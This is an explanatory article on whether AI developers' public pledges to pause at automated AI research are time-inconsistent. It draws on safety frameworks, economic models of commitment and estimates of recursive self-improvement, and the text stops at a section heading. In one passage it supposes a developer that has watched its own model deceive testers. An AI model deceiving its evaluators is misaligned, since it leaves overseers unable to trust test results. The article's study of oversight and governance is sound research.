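# Time inconsistency of AI developers' pledges to pause at automated AI research

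## What the pledges promise and what time inconsistency means

Some companies that build advanced AI have publicly promised to stop training new models, or to delay releasing them, if the models become too dangerous for existing safeguards. One of these dangers is AI that can itself do AI research. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since published safety frameworks, according to Williams and Freund's analysis for the research group GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but few of them promise as much.

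Such a promise is easy to make because the dangerous model does not exist yet and no training run has to stop. Anthropic (2023) noted in its policy that the new commitments did not change its existing products. The company has to keep the promise later, when it may hold a model that can speed up its own research, with rivals close behind and investors waiting for a return. It may then have more to lose by stopping than ever before. But continuing may also be more dangerous than before, and a company that sees the danger may want to stop even if it never promised to. How much a pledge is worth depends on whether the incentive to continue or the incentive to stop turns out stronger.

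### The basic terms

Automated AI research means AI systems doing most or all of the work of designing, training and testing new AI systems. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. It is "full" when no human takes part. OpenAI's risk policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), treats recursive self-improvement and fully automated AI research as the same thing. The distinction is useful because recursive self-improvement can continue for a long time under human direction before the research is automated.

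A pause pledge is a developer's public promise to stop or delay training or deployment if a stated condition is met. A threshold is the stated level of AI capability at which a pledge requires action.

Pausing also differs from pacing. A pause halts a named activity for a fixed time or until a condition holds, whereas a developer that paces its work continues more slowly. People use both words for the same event. When OpenAI held back some of its training in August 2026, it titled the announcement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, while Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, called it slowing in the headline and a pause just below. In the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the newest models it planned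 to release, and had then restarted part of it. Its largest planned run stayed on hold, and smaller runs went on. OpenAI therefore paused its largest run while pacing its work as a whole. To judge whether a company has kept its pledge, one needs to know which of the two it promised, because slowing development does not fulfil a promise to halt it.

Developers have also talked about pacing the technology jointly. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* describes how hard it is for one company to pace the technology, "let alone" for all the leading ones to agree on how. A conditional pledge is a promise to stop only if named others stop too.

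### The if-then form

A pause pledge is roughly a promise that if a model reaches capability C while safeguards S are missing, the developer will stop activity A until S is in place. What the pledge requires in practice depends largely on how the company defines C, S and A, and on who decides that a model has reached C.

Anthropic's 2023 policy set out a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level pairs a set of dangerous capabilities with the protections they require. Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to put the required protections in place. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a later statement welcoming the British government's interest in such schemes, the company called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

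The procedure went as follows. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power the model would have needed without any improvement in technique, and again every three months. It meant the tests to go off early, with a sixfold margin, so that a model which tripped one would still fall short of the capability that worried the company. If a test went off and the next level's protections against theft and escape were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue. If they were not ready, it would pause training and investigate. The investigation could end in several ways:

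- Anthropic might conclude that the test had been too cautious. It would then write a better one, update the policy and resume.
- It might conclude that the model really was close to the next level. Training would then stay stopped until the company had defined that level and put its protections in place.
- It might find that the model had already passed the level. It would then lock down access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and senior staff would consider deleting them.

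Such a pause would be limited, because business partners would keep access to the models they already had and income from those models would continue. Anthropic also committed to managing its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. Automated AI research appeared in the 2023 text only in an early guess at what the fourth level might involve, where it took the form of a model whose weights would be a "massive boost" to a malicious development programme.

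OpenAI's 2025 framework has a threshold for automated AI research. "AI Self-improvement" is one of three kinds of capability the company tracks, alongside biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. A model reaches the lower level, High, if it helps OpenAI as much as giving every one of its researchers a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would. OpenAI then requires tighter security. A model reaches the upper level, Critical, if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it brings about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI's example of such an improvement is going from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks. At Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

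The second route to Critical measures how many times faster AI research moves with AI's help than without it. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. A company that waited for it would learn that it had crossed the line only after several months of research at five times the old speed. The first route, a superhuman research agent, is meant to give earlier warning, but deciding what counts as "superhuman" takes a good deal of judgement.

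OpenAI makes that judgement itself. An internal group of its leaders reviews the test results and makes recommendations, management makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI names outside testers for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement, and that it never defines the safeguards that would end a halt. The critique tentatively proposes a firmer limit, which is to stop once models succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. It admits that the figure is arbitrary, but outsiders could check it. The Critical level for self-improvement is still untried. OpenAI first placed a model at any Critical level on 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, because of the model's cybersecurity skills.

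### How firm the written pledges were

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. To get full marks on the criterion for halting development, a company must commit to pausing development or deployment whenever it cannot show that the required safeguards are working. It must also describe how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable and how it would withdraw a model already in use.

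The scale runs from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. A score of 25% means a partial treatment with few details, and 50% means a structured approach with important gaps. Wording such as "we may" scores lower than "we will". One researcher assigned the first scores, and two others checked them for consistency.

| Score for halting development | Developers |
|---|---|
| 50% | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI |
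| 25% | Amazon, G42, Magic, Microsoft, NVIDIA |
| 10% | Google DeepMind, Naver |
| 0% | Cohere |

No developer scored above 50%, and eight of the twelve scored 25% or below. The top four fell short for different reasons. OpenAI promised a halt but did not address withdrawing a released model. Anthropic was firm about training but vaguer about deployment. Meta promised to stop if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the promise might not apply if a rival had an equally dangerous model. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", which barely commits it to anything. It still tied with OpenAI, which suggests that the scale is coarse in the middle.

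The scores are for documents, so 50% does not mean an even chance that a company would stop. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's conduct can differ from its documents. A firm may be more careful in private than its policy suggests, or it may ignore what it published, as xAI did when it released its model Grok 4 without the safety report its framework called for. The criterion also covers every severe danger in a framework, so a company could score fairly well while promising little about automated AI research.

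Some of the texts have changed since the evaluation, which used version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026, and version 3.1 (2026) took effect that April. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

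### Time inconsistency

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best for its maker when made, and the maker would gain by being bound to it, but it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

Suppose a parent driving to the beach tells two quarrelling children that if they fight again, everyone will go home. The threat is worth making because it may prevent another fight. It would work better if the children knew that the parent would have no choice but to turn round. But if they do fight, turning round would spoil everyone's day, including the parent's, so the parent drives on. Older children work this out in advance and ignore the threat.

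The standard example in economics comes from monetary policy, where Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the idea famous in 1977. A central bank announces that it will hold inflation at 2%, and unions and employers believe it and sign wage contracts on that basis. The bank can then create jobs for a while by letting prices rise by 5%, since wages buy about 3% less than everyone expected and employers can afford more staff. The bank's aims and its knowledge of the economy are the same as before. The only change is that the contracts are now fixed. But the unions can foresee this, so they ask for 5% from the start, and the country ends up with higher inflation and no extra jobs. The bank would have met its own aims better if it had been unable to break its promise. The usual remedy is therefore to take the decision away from politicians with an election to win and give it to an independent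 central bank with a fixed target. This is a binding arrangement, meaning a step taken now that removes a later choice, attaches a penalty to it or gives it to someone else.

A developer that pledges to pause also gets much of the benefit early. Regulators and employees may trust it more, and rivals may copy the pledge, which Anthropic said it wanted. By the time a model reaches the threshold, the developer has already received much of that benefit but still faces the downsides of stopping.

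Breaking the pledge also brings penalties. Williams and Freund think that releasing a model in defiance of Anthropic's old commitment would have drawn heavy public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is also small compared with the cost of training a leading model. A pledge is time-inconsistent only if the developer gains more by continuing than by stopping, even after these penalties. If the danger at the threshold is bad enough for the developer itself, stopping is still its best choice, and the pledge is expensive to keep but not time-inconsistent. A simple model of the decision can help distinguish the two cases.

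### Three things that look the same from outside

A developer that reaches its threshold and continues is time-inconsistent if it meant its promise, events turned out much as it foresaw, no exception in the pledge applies, and it continues because doing so now serves its interests better. An outsider sees only that it continued, which could also happen because the developer never meant the promise, changed its mind on new information, or relied on an exception that was there from the start. The difference matters because a binding arrangement is a good remedy for time inconsistency but a poor one for the other cases. An insincere developer will refuse it, and a developer that has learned something important may be stuck with a rule that no longer makes sense.

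Insincerity is easiest to detect when a company makes its pledge, by offering it a binding arrangement while the threshold is still far off. A company with a time-inconsistent plan would, by definition, gain from being bound to it and should accept, while a company that only wants credit for promising has every reason to decline. Preparation is a weaker sign of sincerity. In 2023 Anthropic said that it would plan its finances for a pause, and would document and test its procedure for pausing training. Outsiders could ask to see the financial reserve and the test results. A refusal doesn't prove insincerity, since an honest company may fear binding itself under so much uncertainty. But that fear is a better reason to refuse a sweeping, permanent rule than a modest step such as showing an auditor how many months of stopped training the company could afford.

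Learning justifies changing a pledge if the company would have written a different one had it known at the start what it knows now. If it has learned that a test raises false alarms, it probably would have, and Anthropic's 2023 procedure allowed for that discovery. If it has learned only that stopping is expensive and rivals are near, the justification is weaker, because a pause pledge is supposed to hold under those conditions. Anthropic's withdrawal in 2026 is hard to judge by this test because it rested partly on competition, which was already obvious in 2023, and partly on the failure of strong regulation to arrive, which was not obvious then.

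Applying the thought experiment requires knowing what the company learned and when, which companies often don't disclose. Two of the twelve, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. The revisions weakened some promises without explanation, so outsiders could not easily tell adaptation from retreat. Stelling and colleagues add that this doubt matters most when a change comes close to a big release decision. A dated record of changes with reasons would help. So would some revisions that made a pledge stricter, because a company that is learning should sometimes find that it had been too lax.

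A built-in exception, or escape clause, allows a developer to continue in stated circumstances. It is the easiest of the three to check, at least in principle, because one can compare the terms as they stood before the threshold came into view with the facts. Both companies wrote one. In 2023, Anthropic could imagine loosening its limits only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. OpenAI's clause is wider. The company may lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. A company that meets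 the terms of its clause has kept its pledge, even if critics think the pledge was weak.

A general right to rewrite the pledge is harder to assess, because it sets no conditions to check the company's conduct against. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its testing rules would probably change over time, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. Both statements were reasonable, since nobody could specify detailed safeguards for systems that did not yet exist. But a company that can amend its pledge a month before crossing the threshold can always comply with the version in force that day. It is fairer to judge the company by the last version it published before it had reason to think the threshold was near.

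## When a developer that promised to stop would keep going

A developer can mean its promise to stop and still prefer to continue when the time comes. Economists have described two ways this can happen, and both could affect a pause pledge. The developer's preferences may shift as the date gets closer. Or its preferences may stay the same, but the people it hoped to influence have already acted.

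### Why the best plan changes

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who plans how to use up a fixed stock of goods over several years and can reconsider the plan at any time. He found that this person generally would not follow the original plan, even if everything turned out as expected.

The reason lies in how people discount the future. Suppose the managers of an AI company give full weight to whatever happens this year and half weight to everything after that. They are considering a pause two years from now that would cause a loss of 8 that year and avert a harm of 12 the year after. Today, the loss counts as 4 and the harm as 6, so the pause looks worthwhile. When the year arrives, the loss counts as 8, but the harm is still a year off and counts as 6. The managers now want to continue, although they have learned nothing new.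 Strotz showed that a plan is safe from such reversals only if the planner discounts at a constant rate, such as 10% for every year of delay, because the relative weight of any two dates then stays the same as they approach.

It is unclear how much companies behave like this. A finance department may use a constant discount rate, but the executives who would have to order a pause may, like other people, give more weight to a funding round next month than to one three years away.

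Strotz thought that someone who foresees the problem can bind themselves in advance, as people do when they join savings clubs that pay poor interest. Otherwise, they can give up the ideal plan for the best one they will actually follow, which he called consistent planning. For a developer, consistent planning would mean promising only what it expects to do at the threshold. That might be a pause of a few weeks, which can be a more honest pledge than an indefinite halt.

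Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found a similar problem that does not depend on impatience. Suppose a government wants no houses on a flood plain and announces that it will never pay for dams there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that once houses are there, the government's best choice will be to protect them. So they build there anyway, and the government pays for dams. The government would have done better with a law against building on the flood plain.

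The general version has two periods. The government chooses policies p₁ and p₂, the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂, and everyone agrees on a measure S of how well things turn out. The public looks ahead, so x₁ depends on p₂ as well as on p₁. A government that waits until the second period will choose p₂ so that

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂p₂) + ∂S/∂p₂ = 0

In words, it adjusts p₂ until a small further change would no longer improve matters, and it treats x₁ as settled. A government that could fix p₂ at the start would have one more thing to consider:

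(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂p₂) + ∂S/∂p₂ + (∂x₁/∂p₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The extra term measures how expecting p₂ changes what people do in the first period, and how much that change matters. The two choices agree only if this term is zero. For a pause pledge, it would be zero if expectations about whether the developer would stop had no effect on anyone's present behaviour, or if that behaviour made no difference to the developer. Neither is likely, since developers publish pledges partly to win over regulators and recruits.

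Kydland and Prescott stress that even a policymaker who weighs the whole future correctly can abandon an earlier plan. When the time comes to act, the policymaker has no reason to count how expectations of that choice affected earlier decisions. In a company, the executives in charge when the threshold is reached may not be the people who made the promise.

If investors expect a developer to continue despite its pledge, they will pay for data centres that make sense only if it does. People build houses on a flood plain for a similar reason, because they expect the government to protect them. Once the data centres are built, stopping is more expensive. If investors had believed the pledge, the developer might have had fewer data centres to leave idle.

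### The stopping condition

A simple model needs five quantities, all measured in the same units. A developer at the threshold stops only if

H + P ≥ G + R + I

- H is the harm the developer expects to bear if it continues, beyond what it would bear anyway if it stopped.
- P is the penalty for breaking its word, such as lost trust, departing staff and fines.
- G is the gain from continuing, after paying for the computers and people involved.
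- R is the ground it would lose to rivals by stopping.
- I is the cost of idle investment, meaning the rent, interest and salaries it would have to go on paying during a pause. Money it has already spent does not belong here.

The model represents the company as a single decision-maker that adds up expected values, which no real board does. It is still useful for separating the pressures and seeing which ones a given remedy would change.

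Harm to outsiders counts in H only to the extent that the developer cares about it or would have to pay for it. Continuing can therefore be the developer's best choice even when it is terrible for everyone else. A rival that is about to build an equally dangerous system affects both R and H. R is high because stopping gives up a lead, and H is low because stopping prevents little of the harm.

The developer's net loss from stopping, not counting any penalty, is C = G + R + I − H. The developer stops only if P is at least C.

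### Two pledges that fail for different reasons

Suppose a developer gains 30 early on, in trust and recruits, if people believe its pledge, and later loses a net 20 by stopping at the threshold. If it has bound itself to stop, it ends up 10 better off than if it had never promised.

An unbound developer reaches the threshold having already gained 30 from its pledge. It would lose 20 by stopping and a penalty of P by continuing, so it breaks its word if P is below 20. With a penalty of 5, it would finish with 25. But recruits and regulators can make the same calculation. If they see that the penalty is too small, they will not believe the pledge, and the developer never gains the 30. It would have been willing to give up as much as 10 for a way to bind itself, because a pledge that it was bound to keep would have brought in 30 and lost it 20.

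If a developer loses 60 by stopping, binding itself to stop leaves it 30 worse off overall. Its mistake was making the pledge, and a stronger binding arrangement would only have guaranteed the loss.

| What the developer does | Result if stopping costs 20 | Result if stopping costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no pledge and continues | 0 | 0 |
| Binds itself and stops | +10 | −30 |
| Is believed, then continues and pays a penalty of 5 | +25 | +25 |
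| Promises, but nobody believes it | 0 at best | 0 at best |

These figures apply if the developer is certain to reach the threshold. If it had thought there was only a one in three chance of reaching it, a cost of 60 would have counted as 20 when it made the promise, and binding itself would again have been worth 10. If it then did reach the threshold, it would have been unlucky, but its pledge would still have been reasonable.

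Uncertainty about the cost also makes binding less attractive. Suppose the developer thinks stopping will probably cost 20 but might cost 60. If the chance of the higher cost is above one in four, the expected cost is more than 30 and a binding pledge is no longer worth making. Strotz gave much the same explanation for why people rarely bind themselves. They are unsure what they will want and what opportunities they will have, so they give something up to keep their options open.

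With B for the benefit of being believed, and a threshold that everyone expects, there are four cases:

- If C is zero or less, the developer stops whether or not it ever promised.
- If C is above zero but no higher than P, it stops because it promised.
- If C is above P but below B, it continues, although it would have gained from being bound. This is time inconsistency.
- If C is above both P and B, it continues, and it would have been right to refuse a binding arrangement.

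A binding arrangement would help the developer by its own standards only in the third case. Outsiders might want one in the fourth case too, because of the harm that H leaves out, but they would have to impose it on the developer.

### The last-period problem

Much of P is trust that the developer would lose in later years, so its size depends on how long the developer expects to need trust. Reinhard Selten's chain-store game, published in 1978, shows how the incentive to protect a reputation can disappear if there is a last occasion on which reputation matters.

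*The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) describes the game, in which a chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If the competitor stays out, the store earns 5 in that town. If the competitor enters, the store can share the market and earn 2, or start a price war and earn 0. The competitor earns 1 by staying out, 2 by sharing and 0 in a price war.

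It seems sensible for the store to fight early and frighten off the rest. Trockel calculates that if it fought the first seven competitors and the next nine then stayed out, it would already have earned 45, compared with 40 from sharing the market in all 20 towns.

But in the twentieth town the store has no later competitors to deter, so it will share the market, and the last competitor enters. A price war in the nineteenth town cannot change what happens in the twentieth, so the store will share that market too, and that competitor also enters. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. If everyone is rational and knows that everyone else is, the store never fights and every competitor enters. Selten called this a paradox because he could not fault the logic but still found it more plausible that the store would fight.

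Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a little doubt about the store's motives is enough to restore reputation's deterrent effect. If competitors think there is a small chance that the store enjoys fighting, even an ordinary store has a reason to fight early to keep them unsure. In one of the paper's examples, the chance is one in ten, and a competitor would gain as much from sharing the market as it would lose in a price war. With 20 towns, the first 17 competitors would stay out, and deterrence would break down only in the last three.

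This is only partly reassuring about pause pledges. It suggests that even developers that do not intend to stop have good reason to keep their promises for years while the threshold is far away. A record of keeping smaller promises would then be weak evidence that a developer will pause when it reaches the threshold.

A company whose model reaches the threshold would still need the trust of customers, staff and regulators, so it may still have reason to keep its pledge. But automated AI research could make some of this trust less valuable. Recruits matter less if AI systems do the research, and regulators matter less if the company expects to outgrow their power over it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) draws on a related idea from the study of war, that a side that expects to grow stronger cannot convincingly promise to keep the present bargain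 later.

A calculation shows how much this could matter. Say that trust is worth 5 to the developer in every future period and that breaking the pledge destroys it for good. The discount factor is the weight the developer gives to the next period relative to this one. It reflects impatience and also the chance that trust will no longer matter by then. With a factor of 0.9, the developer forfeits

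5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 5 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 45

This is well above the 20 the developer would lose by stopping, so it keeps its word. If crossing the threshold makes later trust matter less and the factor falls to 0.7, the developer would lose only 5 × 0.7 / 0.3, or about 12, by continuing, so it breaks its word. Its choice switches at a factor of 0.8, where it would lose 20 either way.

The result depends on the assumption that trust never comes back. If the public forgave the developer after three periods, the forfeit would be about 12 even with a discount factor of 0.9. Quick forgiveness can therefore weaken a pledge as much as a last period can.

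### What companies lose when they miss a target

No developer has yet openly broken a promise to stop at automated AI research, so any estimate of the penalty for breaking one has to come from other kinds of promises. Corporate climate targets are a fairly good comparison, because companies announce them years ahead and get credit at once, while the expense comes later.

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. Of these, 633 (61%) met their targets, 88 (8%) failed, and 320 (31%) stopped reporting on them without disclosing the outcome. The Finnish airline Finnair did not mention its 2020 target in its accounts when the year arrived, and had instead set new targets for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts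 and Evading Accountability* (2025).

Companies may have replaced some of the vanished targets with more ambitious ones. But of the vanished targets whose results Jiang and colleagues could work out from the company's own emissions figures, 63% would have been missed. The pandemic explains little of this, because only 15% of the vanished targets disappeared in 2020.

The failures drew little attention. The press covered three of the 88, and all three companies had admitted the failure themselves. Jiang and colleagues found 78 sustainability reports from the companies that failed, but the companies acknowledged the failure in only 26. Twelve companies issued press releases about targets they had met, but none issued one about a target it had missed or dropped.

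The researchers then looked for consequences. They compared share prices and trading volumes around the dates when the news came out. They also checked whether shareholders filed more environmental proposals, press coverage turned more negative or rating agencies lowered the companies' environmental scores. They found no significant penalty on any of these measures. But press sentiment and environmental scores had improved significantly when the companies first announced the targets. In the model's terms, B was positive and P was close to zero.

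Two exceptions suggest that P depends heavily on publicity. Newspaper headlines reported the failures of Kraft Heinz and FedEx. Over roughly the next two weeks of trading, Kraft Heinz's shares did about 6% worse than expected and FedEx's about 4% worse. Both companies also faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases are too few to establish that the headlines were the cause, but the pattern is worrying because the companies that suffered were among the few that had been candid.

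The earlier calculation can take this into account. If a developer forfeits 45 only when the public notices, it will accept a loss of 20 only if it thinks the public has at least a 44% chance of noticing. If the chance were three in 88, the rate for failed climate targets, the expected penalty would be about 1.5.

AI developers can expect far more attention than that. Only about a dozen have published frameworks, and an open breach by OpenAI or Anthropic would be front-page news. It would be much easier to miss a threshold that the company never says it has reached, or a commitment dropped from the next version of a policy. Climate targets come due on a known date, but an AI developer usually decides for itself when its model has reached the threshold.

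Vanished targets were also more common in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure or a price on carbon. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may lose less by letting a target disappear than by missing it. If so, a larger fine for breaking a pause pledge could lead developers to rewrite their pledges sooner, unless the fine covers rewriting too.

The study also gives some reason for optimism, since most companies did what they had promised with little visible threat of punishment. Many probably found it cheap. Companies kept their promises most often in industries such as health care and finance, which emit relatively little, and least often in materials and energy. This fits the stopping condition, since a company with a low C doesn't need much of a penalty to keep its word. But C is unlikely to be low for a pause at the threshold.

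### Whether a developer can sincerely intend to stop

If the executives can foresee all this, they may not be able to mean the promise when they make it. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) illustrates this difficulty. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A perfectly reliable brain scanner will check your intention at midnight. If you have it, the money will be in your account by morning, and you can keep the money without drinking the toxin.

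A million dollars is worth a day's illness. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking cannot change that, so you will have good reason not to drink and none to do it. You know this tonight, so you cannot really intend to drink. Kavka concluded that people cannot intend something just because intending it would benefit them. Their reasons for acting limit what they can intend, just as evidence limits what they can believe.

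A developer that expects C to be greater than P is in a similar position. It would gain from intending to stop, but it expects to have no sufficient reason to stop. If Kavka is right, it cannot sincerely pledge to stop unless it is too optimistic about its incentives at the threshold. This leaves fewer cases of time inconsistency, because a developer with good foresight and no binding arrangement would be insincere from the start.

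According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen are the best-known philosophers to disagree. They defend what McClennen called resolute choice, which means judging a plan as a whole and then carrying it out. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) gives the example of two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The first needs help next week and could return it the week after, but he will then sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect. If he always chooses whatever is best from the moment of choice onward, he will not return the help. His neighbour knows this, so they each harvest alone.

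Gauthier thinks that this farmer has misunderstood his reasons. The farmer would do best by giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it, but he cannot choose that as a plan, because an assurance he plans to break is not sincere. Of the plans he can choose, the best is to give the assurance and honour it. That is his reason to help when the time comes, even though he would then be better off leaving for Florida.

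*How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* (Mintoff 2002) quotes Gauthier's condition that someone should honour a commitment only if doing so leaves them better off than if they had made no commitment. A developer that gained 30 from its pledge and would lose 20 by stopping is still 10 ahead, so it should stop. A developer that would lose 60 by stopping would end up 30 behind and may reconsider.

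Gauthier's reply seems persuasive as an account of how a developer could rationally keep its word, but it gives outsiders less reason to expect that the developer will. Gauthier assumes that the neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and that the farmer is a poor liar. Regulators cannot judge directors' sincerity this well, and the directors who intend to pause may have left by the time the pause is due. A board may also reject Gauthier's view of rationality and consider only what is best for the company from that day on.

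Kavka's billionaire forbids you to sign a contract to give away your fortune if you fail to drink, because the contract would give you an outside reason to drink. A developer is free to make this kind of arrangement, by agreeing to forfeit something if it keeps going. That would raise P above C, and the executives could then sincerely intend to stop because they would expect to have a reason to.

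### When the danger rises too

The argument so far is most open to objection on H, which it has kept in the background. The model that makes continuing so profitable may also make it frightening. A developer close to the threshold may have watched its model deceive testers, while one far from it has to guess at the danger. The closer developer may also have more to lose, since a company worth 1,000 loses ten times as much in ruin as a company worth 100. In the worst outcomes its executives could die, and no profit would make up for that. If H grows quickly enough, even a developer that made no promise will stop.

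Everything therefore depends on how fast the terms grow in relation to one another. Writing Δ for the change in each term between the day of the promise and the day of the threshold, the pledge weakens exactly when

ΔG + ΔR + ΔI > ΔH + ΔP

A pledge fails if G + R + I is greater than H + P at the threshold. It can weaken a good deal without failing if it started with a large enough margin.

Suppose that on the day of the promise G, R and I would add up to 20, while H is 15 and P is 10. The developer would stop, because H and P together exceed the other three by 5. By the time it reaches the threshold, G, R and I add up to 70 and P is still 10. If H has risen to 65, the pledge is as strong as before. If H is 62, the pledge is weaker but holds, and if H is below 60, it fails. If P has also dropped to 5, because trust matters less after the threshold, H has to reach 65 to prevent failure.

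A developer can be very afraid of the danger and still have a low H, because H includes only the harm that stopping would prevent. Suppose a company is worth 1,000 and estimates a 6% chance of ruin if it continues. If stopping would remove all of that risk, H is 60. If a rival would create most of the same danger anyway, stopping might lower the chance only to 5%, and H is 10. A joint pause would change both sides of the condition, lowering R and raising H. A developer could therefore keep a pledge to pause if its rivals also pause, even where it would break a promise to stop alone.

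The developer loses income and its lead as soon as it stops, while the harm it averts may be months or years away and might never have happened. If its managers discount the future as Strotz supposed, they will give that harm less weight than the immediate losses. H would then have to grow faster than the condition suggests for the pledge to stay as strong.

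## How the payoff to continuing grows

A developer that stops gives up the research it would have done in the meantime. If AI systems do much of that research, and do it faster with each new model, the developer gives up more progress by pausing later for the same length of time. This is the main reason to expect G, the gain from continuing in the stopping condition, to rise as a developer gets closer to the threshold.

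### The feedback loop

The loop starts when a company trains a model that can do some research tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, running it and fixing whatever breaks. The company's researchers give the model those tasks and get through more experiments. Some of the experiments lead to better training methods, so the next model is more capable than it would have been, or arrives sooner. The new model can take on tasks the old one could not, and research speeds up again.

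The loop could become much stronger once AI can do all of the work, because a company can run many copies of a model at once. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading developer's computers could do the work of at least two million top researchers, provided that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models. The leading companies employ thousands. If the AI researchers found a way to halve the computing power a model needs, the company could run twice as many copies almost immediately. Better chips take years to design and manufacture, so Chan and colleagues focus on software.

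Several things slow the loop down. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments need computing power, and training needs data. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more no matter how skilled its designers are. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, and thinks that earlier models neglected it. If each trip improves the software by the same percentage and no trip can take less than a month, progress may become very fast, but the software's growth rate will eventually stop rising.

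### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation. Write A for the efficiency of the company's AI software and E for its research effort. Then, leaving out a constant,

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

Here λ measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. If AI does all the research and computing power stays fixed, doubling the software level A also doubles research effort E. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so each improvement makes the next one come sooner if the ratio r = λ/β, the "returns to research effort", is above 1. If r is below 1, progress slows over time, even though AI still helps.

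In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the underlying figures, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Doubling the software's efficiency then multiplies the top of the fraction by 2.64 and the bottom by 2.01. Progress becomes 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, nine doublings take about 17 months, after which progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

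This forecast is fragile. Ho and Whitfill's 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so the data for two of them are compatible with a loop that fades. A λ of 1.40 is also surprising because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery. Economists usually expect less than double, since researchers duplicate one another's work, and Ord's version of the equation limits λ to 1. The estimate may be high because computing power was growing quickly in the same years and produced some of the progress attributed to researchers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make r look too high, but point out that most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training.

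All of this assumes that AI does the research without people. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive a condition that can apply while people still do much of the research. They find that the loop would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score, made research at least 15% more productive. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

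Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's researchers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. If the researchers had really only doubled their productivity, the figure would be just over 4%. Reaching 15% would have required a more than ninefold gain, so the loop was probably not self-sustaining over that period. But 9% is an average, and the economists think that the benefit of each point is increasing. In a note published in July by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, two of them wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

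### Whether computing power limits the gain

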